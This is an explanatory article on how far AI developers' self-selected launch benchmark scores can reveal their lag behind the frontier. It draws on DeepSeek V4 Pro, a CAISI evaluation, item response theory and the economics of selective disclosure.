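# Whether a Lab's Published Benchmark Scores Reveal How Far It Trails the Frontier

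## Benchmarks, the frontier and capability gaps

AI developers publish test scores with new models, and readers use them to judge how far a developer trails the best systems. The results that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose to report for its April 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, implied a lag of about two months, while results from a US government test suite implied about eight months.

Both estimates come from the *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Explaining why they differ requires defining a few terms.

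A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real bugs in software projects, and automatic tests check whether the model's fix works. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given date. The term normally covers only publicly released models, because outsiders can rarely test others, though a developer may have a stronger model in-house. A capability gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best model and the frontier. The lag is the same gap measured in time, or how many months earlier a frontier model reached the trailing model's current level.

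### Model cards and launch tables

Developers usually release a model with a model card or a longer technical report that describes the model, how they trained and tested it, and what it is suited for. These documents have no settled template. In September 2026, NIST was still taking comments on a first draft of its *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*.

Most readers go straight to the launch table, which lists benchmarks down the side and the new model and its rivals across the top. The main one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, has 22 rows and six columns. It compares DeepSeek's own model with three closed American models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two Chinese open-weight models (Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. The table also gives each model's reasoning setting,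 such as "Max" or "xHigh", which can greatly affect scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 7.7% with reasoning switched off and 37.7% at the maximum setting.

Fifteen of the 132 cells are blank, all of them in the rivals' columns. DeepSeek gave a reason for some: the Kimi and GLM services were too busy to answer its queries, and GPT-5.4 failed to respond to many of the long-document tasks. DeepSeek's own column is full, but DeepSeek chose the benchmarks. Coverage, the share of relevant benchmarks for which a model has a published score, depends on which benchmarks count as relevant. Of the nine that CAISI used, DeepSeek's table has two, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek could not have run all of the others, because PortBench, a programming test, is CAISI's own and not public. Unlike a blank cell, a benchmark that the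 developer left out can't be seen in the table.

The developer also chooses which rival models to compare against and which test settings to use. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, collected examples in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with the scores OpenAI had published a year earlier for the first public GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, an exam across 57 academic subjects, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step, but listed rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan did not attribute these choices to deliberate deception, and he still thought Claude 3 was slightly the better model.

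### Who runs the tests, and with what

A self-reported score is one the model's developer measured and published. An independent evaluation is done by someone else, such as a government institute like CAISI, a research group, or the people who built the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs some benchmarks itself under constant settings and collects other results from official leaderboards and primary sources.

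Some leaderboards use scores from one group that tests every model, while others compile scores that developers and volunteers submit. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, traced the origin of the scores for 17 well-known benchmarks and found that a single independent evaluator had run every model under comparable settings for only six of them. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 70% of the scores came from developers' own reports. Independent tests that follow a release get less attention than the scores published at launch, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, which argues that outside auditors should produce the launch scores.

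A model attempts a benchmark's tasks through a harness, the software, prompts, tools and budget it is given. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides the sources of variation in scores into the benchmark's setup (how the prompt describes the task, how the scoring works) and access to the model (for example, which company's servers it runs on). The harness matters most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. In Epoch AI's experiments with SWE-bench Verified, changing only the controlling software shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder. Anthropic found that strict memory limits can also affect results, because a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

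A different harness can change the gap between two models as well as their scores. For SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek used in-house software with two tools and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, an evaluation toolkit, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). DeepSeek reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, effectively a tie. CAISI measured 79% for Opus and 74% for V4 Pro. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, agent software and budget.

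### Percentage points, scale units and months

Subtracting one model's score from another's is the simplest way to state the gap between them, but the result depends on the benchmark. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied at 96% on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics competition. They were 7 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 34 points apart on PortBench, where the model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language.

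Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, gets around this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. CAISI uses its simplest form. The probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. If θ = 2 and δ = 1, then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.

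The formula depends only on the difference between θ and δ, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Rearranged, the formula is θ − δ = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, on any task. CAISI scales ability so that 200 extra points triple the odds. It put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 12 times as high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, with a separate steepness for each benchmark. Its method underlies Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score.

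Take two invented models: Alder, at the frontier, with θ = 3, and Birch with θ = 2. On three benchmarks, each made up of equally difficult tasks, the curve gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Difficulty δ | Alder | Birch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Middling | 2.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Hard | 6 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The gap in ability is one unit in every row. Someone who saw only the easy benchmark, or only the hard one, would think the two models were nearly equal. In an extreme example from Ho and colleagues, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

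This is because the curve flattens at both ends. Its slope at a score of p is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a small error in the score produces an error in estimated ability about five times larger at 95% than at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* finds nearly the same ratio with a toy model of FrontierMath's hardest tier, in which a score of 50% fixes a model's ECI to within 0.75 points and a score of 95% only to within 4. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score near the maximum and it no longer separates them.

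The number of months Birch is behind depends on how fast the frontier was moving, so it can't be worked out from a gap in percentage points or scale units alone. If Birch comes out in December and the first frontier model with θ = 2 came out in June, the lag is six months. If that earlier model had come out the previous December instead, the lag would be twelve months, with every score in the table unchanged. It would then be correct to describe Birch as 3 points, one unit or a year behind.

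The frontier moves in jumps, with several companies taking turns advancing it, and there is no fixed rate for converting benchmark points into months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January at four months, or 8 ECI points. It compared 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Looking back and looking forward

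Birch's six months are a backward-looking lag, the time since the frontier reached Birch's level. A forward-looking lag is the time until the trailing developer reaches the frontier's current level. If Birch's developer gains one unit of ability a year, it needs twelve months to match Alder's current level, twice the backward-looking lag. A developer that improves faster than the frontier did would have a forward-looking lag shorter than its backward-looking one.

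*How far behind are open models* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which crossed several of the same score thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. That gap can be assigned to September, to show how long o1-preview's lead would last, or to January, to show how old the level was that R1 had just reached. The paper dates gaps the second way, while conceding that the forward-looking question is often more interesting. The forward-looking approach is hard to apply to recent leads, because if no open model has yet passed a threshold that closed models have, the length of the gap is still unknown. An average that left out these cases would omit some of the longest gaps.

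Two people who both look backward can still get different answers, because they may match the trailing model to different predecessors. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. DeepSeek V4 Pro equals Claude Sonnet 4.6 on that index, which makes the lag 2.2 months. But CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated the exercise for open-weight models in general, using the ECI instead of the Intelligence Index, and also found a noticeably different curve of lags over time.

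### What a reader has to assume

Using a lab's launch benchmarks to estimate how far it trails the frontier requires three assumptions, each of which can fail on its own: that the scores are accurate, that they are representative, and that they measure the ability the reader cares about.

A published score is accurate if someone else running the same benchmark would get the same result. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score of about 90%, so an inaccurate score on that benchmark does not explain why the two-month and eight-month estimates differ.

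Even if all 22 of DeepSeek's results are accurate, they could understate its gap to the frontier if the model does worse on benchmarks that are not in the table. The choice of benchmarks matters because models have different strengths and weaknesses, although the logistic model represents ability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. A table with only SWE-bench Verified would therefore make Claude models look more capable overall than they are. CAISI guarded against this kind of selection by committing to its benchmark suite before it saw the results.

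Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise the score without raising the ability. A rerun will not expose it, because the rerun gives the same inflated number. Suppose Birch has memorised the answers to a fifth of the middling benchmark. Its score rises from 38% to 50%, and its estimated ability on the fitted curve is 2.5 instead of 2, which halves its apparent gap to Alder. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, whose owner keeps the questions from the public. CAISI's suite has two, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. "Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

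Even a clean score may have little to do with the work a reader has in mind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such tests cannot serve every purpose of evaluation. DeepSeek made a similar point in *DeepSeek-V4* and built some of its own tests, including 30 programming tasks drawn from its engineers' daily work. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 67% of them, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 70% and was five months older.

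## How missing scores distort an estimated gap

Suppose a lab runs ten benchmarks on its new model and publishes five of the results. Converting each result to ECI points gives ten estimates of the model's ability on one scale. The estimates will differ, partly by chance and partly because models are better at some things than others. Assume they follow a bell curve around the model's true level with a standard deviation of 5 points, a round number chosen for illustration. About two thirds of the estimates would then fall within 5 points of the true level.

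If the lab drew its five benchmarks at random, their average would typically miss the true level by about 2.2 points (5/√5), as often too low as too high. Publishing the best five instead makes the average nearly always too high. In ten draws from a bell curve, the top five lie on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 standard deviations above the centre. Their mean is 0.74, so the published average overstates the model's level by 0.74 × 5 = 3.7 points. The frontier has lately risen by about 15 ECI points a year, so 3.7 points is about three months of progress.

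The size of the error depends on how much the lab leaves out:

| Benchmarks run | Results published | Overstatement in standard deviations | In ECI points | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | best 8 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | best 5 | 0.74 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | best 3 | 1.07 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | best 5 | 1.21 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

A reader can't tell the two rows with five published results apart, because they see five scores in either case. Publishing more scores doesn't help if the lab is still as selective. If it published the best 50 of 100 results, random error would shrink to under a point, but the published average would still be about 4 points too high.

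The estimated gap can be distorted even if no score is inflated. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of how sellers reveal quality, describes the same effect with rating agencies. When sellers can shop around and disclose only the ratings they like, the disclosed ratings are biased even if every agency's own estimate is unbiased. Rerunning the published benchmarks only partly reveals the problem. A rerun will lower scores that were lucky, but it will confirm scores that the lab picked to show the model's real strengths, and the average of those scores will still overstate the model's overall ability.

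A model can be stronger than a rival in some areas and weaker in others. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, scored 65%, yet according to Chan the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, and most people now consider it the better model for most uses. The choice of tests can also change the apparent size of a lead. In Chan's figures for the Claude 3 Opus launch, Opus led the original GPT-4 by 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, 7 on MATH (competition mathematics), 15 on GPQA and 18 on HumanEval (short programming tasks), an average of 10. Anthropic published all four scores, but a reader who had seen only GPQA and HumanEval would have put the lead at 16 points, and one who had seen only MMLU and MATH would have put it at less than 4.

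### Choosing the best comparisons

A lab may choose which scores to publish by how well they compare with a rival's, rather than by how high they are. Suppose the invented lab publishes the five of its ten benchmarks on which it does best relative to one rival, whose results also scatter with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two models' scatter is independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points. Publishing only those five then makes the lab look 0.74 × 7.1 = 5.2 points better against the rival, or about four months. Half of that comes from benchmarks that happen to suit the lab's model, and half from benchmarks that happen not to suit the rival's.

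Independence is a strong assumption. A benchmark may be harder for every model than its estimated difficulty implies, which lowers both scores and hardly changes the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scatter, the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points again and the bias falls back to 3.7.

If the leader and follower each publish their own best five of ten results, each average is 3.7 points too high, but the estimated gap is still right on average. The errors no longer cancel when one lab is more selective than the other. A leader with few weak results might publish eight of its ten, which overstates its average by 1.6 points, while the follower publishes five. The gap then looks 2.1 points, or nearly two months, too small. The two averages also come from different sets of tests. If both labs independently choose five of the same ten benchmarks,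 they will share only two or three on average, and real developers, who pick from a much longer list, often share few.

When both labs choose which scores to publish by comparison, their tables distort the gap in opposite directions. If the true gap is 10 ECI points, or eight months, the estimate from the follower's table will be about 4.8 points, a little under four months, and the estimate from the leader's will be about 15.2 points, or twelve months. Averaging the two would give roughly the true gap, but a reader with only the follower's launch table can't do that.

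The arithmetic is the same for a developer that tests several variants of a model in private and publishes only the best variant's score.

### Easy tests shrink the gap

The choice of benchmarks can mislead even without scatter, because the logistic curve flattens near the maximum. One more unit of ability (a logit) raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the scale, but only from 95% to 98% near the top.

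A table's average gap therefore depends on its mix of easy and middling tests. Suppose a table has four benchmarks like the easy one where Alder and Birch were 3 points apart, and one like the middling one where they were 24 apart. Birch then trails by about 7 points on average. With one easy benchmark and four middling ones, it trails by about 20. A follower that picked the benchmarks where it lost by the fewest percentage points would fill its table with easy tests and tests so hard that both models fail nearly everything, even if no one intended that. A leader that wanted to show off its advantage would pick tests of middling difficulty.

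A reader can undo the compression by converting each percentage back into logits, but this makes the error larger. On a benchmark with 200 questions, chance alone gives the estimated gap between a 50% model and a 73% model a standard error of about 0.2 logits. Between a 95% model and a 98% model, the standard error is about 0.6 logits, on a true gap of 1 logit. Three or four answers going the other way can make the follower look level with the leader or twice as far behind.

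Mistakes in the answer key further distort the estimated gap near the top of the scale. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, so that even a perfect model scores 97%. The 95% and 98% become about 92% and 95%, and converting those scores to logits gives a gap of 0.5, about half the real one. In the middle of the scale, the same mistakes reduce the estimated gap by only about 5%.

Some small differences have causes other than saturation. Opus led GPT-4 by 0.03 logits on MMLU (86.8% to 86.4%) and by 0.6 logits on GPQA. A 0.6-logit lead on MMLU would have been about 6 points, which a reader could easily have seen. So the near-tie on MMLU mostly reflects how the two models did on that particular test rather than the ceiling. Chan advises against reading anything into differences of less than one percentage point, especially where all the models already do well.

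### What silence implies

Two months after Anthropic launched Claude 3, OpenAI announced GPT-4o with scores on six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. Economists call the formal version of this suspicion unravelling. Grossman (1981) set it out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, as did Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*.

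Imagine five labs whose models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on some test. Readers know the five scores but not which lab has which. If nobody publishes, readers credit every lab with the average, 70. The labs with 80 and 90 gain by publishing, so they do. Readers now know that the remaining labs have 50, 60 or 70, and they credit each with 60. The lab with 70 therefore gains by publishing too, which lowers the average for the remaining two to 55, so the lab with 60 also publishes. The lab with 50 has nothing to gain by publishing, but readers can infer its score because it is the only one left.

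In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but cannot lie about it, and he earns more when the buyer buys more. Milgrom showed that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he conceals something only if the buyer will then rate the product at least as highly as the full data would justify. The buyer's estimate is therefore never below the truth. But a buyer who understands the salesman's incentives cannot overestimate on average, so the estimate must equal the truth in every case, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

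Milgrom also worked out a case that looks much like a launch table. A salesman has N results, but the buyer can take in only k. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The same reasoning gives readers of benchmark scores a crude correction, which is to judge the model by its lowest published score instead of the average. In the example with ten results and five published, the lowest published score is on average only 0.6 ECI points above the model's true level, while the average of the published scores is 3.7 points above it. But the reader has to know N. If the lab ran twenty benchmarks and published its best five, even the lowest of them is on average 3.7 points too high.

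Milgrom acknowledged that his result assumes a buyer who can tell when the seller is withholding information. He suggested treating N as a random number that the buyer cannot check, but did not pursue the idea. A reader of a launch table usually cannot check how many tests a lab ran either, because the lab has no obligation to list them.

### When the reader can't tell whether a score exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this problem for company managers. He asked why they withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Because some silent managers have nothing to disclose, investors can't assume the worst about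 all of them, and unravelling stops partway.

A small calculation shows where it stops. Let a lab's score on some test be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and let q be the probability that the lab ran the test. A lab that has a score publishes it if it is higher than what readers would assume from silence. Call that assumed score t. It has to equal the actual average among silent labs, which are a mixture of labs without a score (average 50) and labs hiding a score below t (average t/2). Solving for t gives

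t = 100 × s / (1 + s), with s = √(1 − q)

If readers are sure that the lab ran the test, q = 1 and t = 0, so labs hide no scores, which is called complete unravelling. At q = 0.9, labs hide scores below 24. At q = 0.3, they hide scores below 46, almost the entire bottom half.

An even simpler version is useful for reading an actual table. Suppose a score is equally likely to be good or bad, the lab ran the test with probability q, and it publishes only good results. A reader then sees a score only if the lab ran the test and the result was good, which has probability 0.5q. Silence has probability 1 − 0.5q. All the bad cases, with probability 0.5, end in silence. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

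P(bad | silence) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5q)

For q = 0.9 this is 91%, and for q = 0.3 it is 59%, not much more than the 50% the reader started with. If results scatter by 5 ECI points, as before, and a good result is one above the model's true level while a bad result is one below it, then good results average about 4 points above that level and bad ones about 4 points below. A missing score is then on average 3.3 points below the true level if q = 0.9, but only 0.7 points below it if q = 0.3.

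In the formula, a model that would score badly ends up with no published score, whether the lab hid the result or never ran the test. The reader therefore doesn't need to know how often labs hide bad results, only how likely the lab would have been to run the test and publish the score if the model had done well. If the lab would almost certainly have done so, because every rival reports the benchmark and the lab reported it for its previous model, a missing score is strong evidence that the model does badly on it. The evidence is weak if a good score would probably have gone unreported too.

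### Whether people draw the inference

Unravelling also needs readers who are sceptical about missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. The sender could disclose or withhold private information, and the receiver then acted on whatever the sender had disclosed. If the theory held, even senders with unfavourable information would disclose it, because receivers would punish them for withholding it.

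Senders in the experiment disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' choices fitted their stated beliefs, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders anticipated this mistaken belief and took advantage of it.

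The game did not involve AI, and professional analysts may do better than laboratory subjects. Still, the feedback condition is hard for readers of launch tables to meet. To learn from experience what a missing score tends to hide, they would have to find an independent result for that benchmark later and compare it with what they had assumed.

Sellers in everyday markets also disclose incompletely. Dranove and Jin observe that hospitals with high rankings tend to advertise them while average hospitals don't, and that restaurants usually haven't disclosed their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to. If some customers don't notice a missing rating, or assume it would have been fine, a mediocre seller does better by withholding its rating.

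### Good products with undisclosed scores

In some theories, strong sellers also stay silent, so silence is not always a sign of low quality. The basic unravelling argument assumes that quality has a single dimension and that all buyers want the same thing. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, dropped both assumptions and found cases in which a firm may decline to reveal its quality, whether good or bad, even though disclosure costs nothing. Fuller information can make buyers more willing to switch and so intensify price competition, which can hurt the better firm too. An AI developer whose customers already value it for one strength might likewise see little benefit in publishing a table that compares it with rivals on everything.

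Dranove and Jin's review covers other reasons of this kind. A seller with a high rating today may worry that publishing it will oblige it to publish next year's, which may well be lower because an unusually good result is hard to repeat. All cigarette manufacturers, even those with less harmful products, were reluctant to disclose long-term harm because the information would have reduced demand for every brand. AI developers could be in a similar position when every model does poorly on a benchmark, since even the best of them would gain little from publishing a low score. In the Bayes example, such motives lower the chance that a good score would have been published, so a missing score is weaker evidence of a poor one.

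### Innocent reasons for a blank

Scores are often missing for reasons unrelated to strategy. Some of these reasons are easy to check from outside the lab, and they don't all affect the estimate in the same way.

A missing score is clearly no evidence of how a model would do on a test that the lab could not have run. For example, PortBench is private to CAISI, so its absence from DeepSeek's launch table is no evidence of how DeepSeek V4 Pro would do on it. In the formula, q is zero and the probability of a bad score stays at 50%.

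A model that accepts only text can't take a benchmark made up of images. Its missing score is not evidence about its ability with language or code, so anyone estimating a gap in those areas should leave the benchmark out. But an estimate of the gap in overall ability should count the missing score as a failure, because the model lacks an ability that its rivals have. Dropping the benchmark from that estimate would make the model look closer to the frontier than it is.

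Labs also stop reporting benchmarks once they are saturated. Readers lose little information when this happens, and dropping an easy benchmark removes a score that would make the gap look smaller. Timing helps distinguish this from concealment. If rivals dropped the benchmark around the same time, the lab probably wasn't hiding a bad score. If rivals still report it, their scores still differ widely, and the lab published a score for its previous model, then the lab would very likely have published a good result, so concealment is the more likely explanation.

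Sometimes a score is missing because the available result is for a different version of the benchmark. The benchmark's owners may have corrected or replaced questions, or rivals may have used another harness. A careful lab may leave a blank rather than publish a misleading comparison. In that case, the reader has no reason to assume the score is low and can look for the result on the other version and treat it as a rougher measurement. This explanation is less persuasive if the lab mixed versions elsewhere in the same table.

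Blanks in a rival's column need separate treatment because the lab that made the table had different reasons for leaving them. If the rival never published a score and the lab could not measure one, as when DeepSeek found the Kimi and GLM services too busy, the blank is weak evidence of how the rival would have scored. If the rival published a score under comparable conditions and the lab left it out, the score was more likely high. Filling such a blank with a low or average number would make the gap look smaller than it is.

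Cost is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely know a lab's testing budget. It also matters whether the lab was avoiding the cost of running a test or the cost of publishing a result it already had. Economists have studied the second kind. Dranove and Jin explain that only sellers above some threshold of quality then find disclosure worthwhile. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and publishing costs a lab as much as losing 5 points of reputation, labs with scores below 10 stay silent. Readers can therefore still infer a low score from silence, and a very low one when disclosure costs little. Adding a row to a launch table costs almost nothing, so the cost of publishing can hardly explain a missing score.

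Running a test can be expensive, especially when a model must work through long tasks with tools. If a lab decides which tests to run before it has any idea how the model will do, the expense lowers q for good and bad models alike, and a missing score becomes close to uninformative. But labs can often guess from earlier models or small internal trials. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that sellers may choose not to find out how good their products are. For example, a drug company that had to disclose every study of side effects might conduct fewer. A lab that pays for an expensive benchmark only when it expects to do well can truthfully say that it has no score to report. The reader should be nearly as suspicious as if the lab had hidden a result, because the lab would have run the test on a model likely to score well.

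## What eleven developers reported with their 2025 releases

Outsiders rarely know how many tests a lab ran, but they can count the results it chose to feature. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) did this in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* for 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. The announcements featured 231 different benchmarks, 146 of which (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements.

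Four of the developers are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI). Baack and colleagues chose the developers for their standing on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models using users' votes between their answers, and their place on Stanford University's list of notable models. They read each model's main announcement, usually a press release or blog post, and recorded the benchmarks by hand. In their published data, *benchmarking cultures 25*, a benchmark counts only if the announcement names it and gives a result in a main table or figure. Of the 139 releases, 27 featured no benchmarks.

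### How many tests two developers share

AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, was the most common benchmark, appearing in 46.8% of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most common, a translation of MMLU into other languages, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth, another mathematics competition called HMMT 2025, appeared in 16.0%.

If developers chose benchmarks for two releases independently at these rates, the chance that both releases featured AIME 2025 would be 22% (0.468²), and the chance that both featured HMMT 2025 would be under 3%. On average, the two releases would share only one or two of the fifteen most common benchmarks. Two general-purpose models released around the same time probably share more, because the 139 releases also include specialist models.

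Developers share more benchmarks over a whole year. Of the benchmarks, 13.0% were used by exactly two developers, 10.0% by three, 4.8% by four and 1.7% by five, which leaves about 17 that six or more developers used. A benchmark with three users is shared by three pairs of developers, and one with four users by six pairs. Adding up these pairs across all the benchmarks and dividing by the 55 possible pairs gives an average of 8 to 21 shared benchmarks per pair, depending on how many developers used the last 17.

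With so few shared benchmarks, estimates of the gap between two models have a wide margin of error even when developers report honestly. In the earlier example with independent scatter, the difference between two models on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 7.1 ECI points. If two announcements share two benchmarks, the standard error of the estimated gap is 7.1/√2, or 5 points, which is about four months of progress at the frontier. With eight shared benchmarks, it is 2.5 points, or two months. For comparison, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models in early 2026 at four months.

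A single launch table can compare two models on many more benchmarks, because the developer can test its rivals itself. Mistral's *Benchmarks* page says the company may report results on public and private benchmarks at launch, for its own models and for competitors'. Every row then has two scores, but one of the two competitors chose the benchmarks and ran the tests. If a benchmark is private, no one else can repeat the comparison.

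Comparable models have somewhat more benchmarks in common than the 63.2% figure suggests. The list includes tests of speech translation and image editing, which are irrelevant to most language models. It also lists some versions of a benchmark separately, so GPQA Diamond and two other sets of GPQA questions count as three benchmarks. The study covers only 2025, and more than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during that year. One of them, IMOAnswerBench, came out in November, so a second developer had less than two months to adopt it.

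Of the 231 benchmarks, 89 appeared in only one release. Another 57 appeared in several releases but were each reported by only one developer. These 57 can show how much a developer has improved on its own earlier models, but they can't show how far it is from a rival unless someone tests the rival on them too.

### Leaders and followers feature different tests

Baack and colleagues separated closed models from open-weight ones and Western developers from Chinese ones, but they did not sort developers by how close they were to the frontier. Because the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, the split between closed and open-weight models is a rough guide to what leaders and followers reported.

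To rank the benchmarks, they took the square root of the number of developers using a benchmark times the number of releases featuring it. This stops a prolific developer from dominating the list. A benchmark in 20 releases by one developer scores 4.5, for example, while one in eight releases by five developers scores 6.3. The ranks below are for eight of the fifteen most popular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Closed | Open-weight | West | China |
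|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 14 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 16 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 11 | 2 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
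| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 35 | 6 | 14 | 8 |

The largest difference between closed and open-weight models is on MMLU, which ranked sixth for open-weight models and 35th for closed ones. GPT-4o had already scored over 87% on it in 2024, so by 2025 it did little to separate the leading models. Readers comparing a new open-weight model with a closed one on MMLU may have to use an older closed model's score, and small differences in score can hide large gaps in ability. Both problems make the open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. Developers may still have another reason to report MMLU, because many open-weight models are small and the test can still distinguish between small models.

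MMMU ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. Text-only models can't be tested on it, so its low rank among Chinese developers may be partly because some of their models couldn't process images.

Of the benchmarks featured for closed models, 23.7% appeared with only one model, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models. The smaller number of closed releases (35, against 94 open-weight ones) should by itself have made repeats less likely among closed models. Developers of closed models therefore seem to have been more consistent in which benchmarks they reported, although the variety of specialist open-weight models may explain some of the difference.

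Even the benchmarks that both groups often feature cover a narrow range of abilities. Four of the fifteen most popular test only mathematics, which also makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond is almost all physics and chemistry. A gap estimated from these tests therefore mostly reflects ability in mathematics and science, and a lab that is strong in those subjects will look closer to the frontier than it would on other tasks, such as legal work.

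### Measurement or marketing

Baack and colleagues argue that developers use featured benchmarks to tell a story of progress, and that they put market positioning ahead of scientific comparison. Part of their evidence is how developers describe the tests. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the releases that featured it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes labeled it a reasoning benchmark, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Because labels vary this way, someone who compares two labs' "reasoning" results may be comparing a programming test with a science exam.

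Developers also featured 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, including ten by OpenAI. More than half came out in 2025. *benchmarking cultures 25* lists OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 as the original source of the GraphWalks benchmark, so no rival could have published a score on it before that launch. A company that designs a test around its own product is likely to choose tasks that the product handles well, though it may also have good reasons to write its own tests, as DeepSeek did to cover its engineers' daily work.

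Criticism of a benchmark did not seem to stop developers from reporting it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report. Developers may have kept using it because its name looked impressive in a results table, or because readers expected the score and rivals were reporting it. The review also covered only chemistry and biology questions, which make up less than a fifth of the exam.

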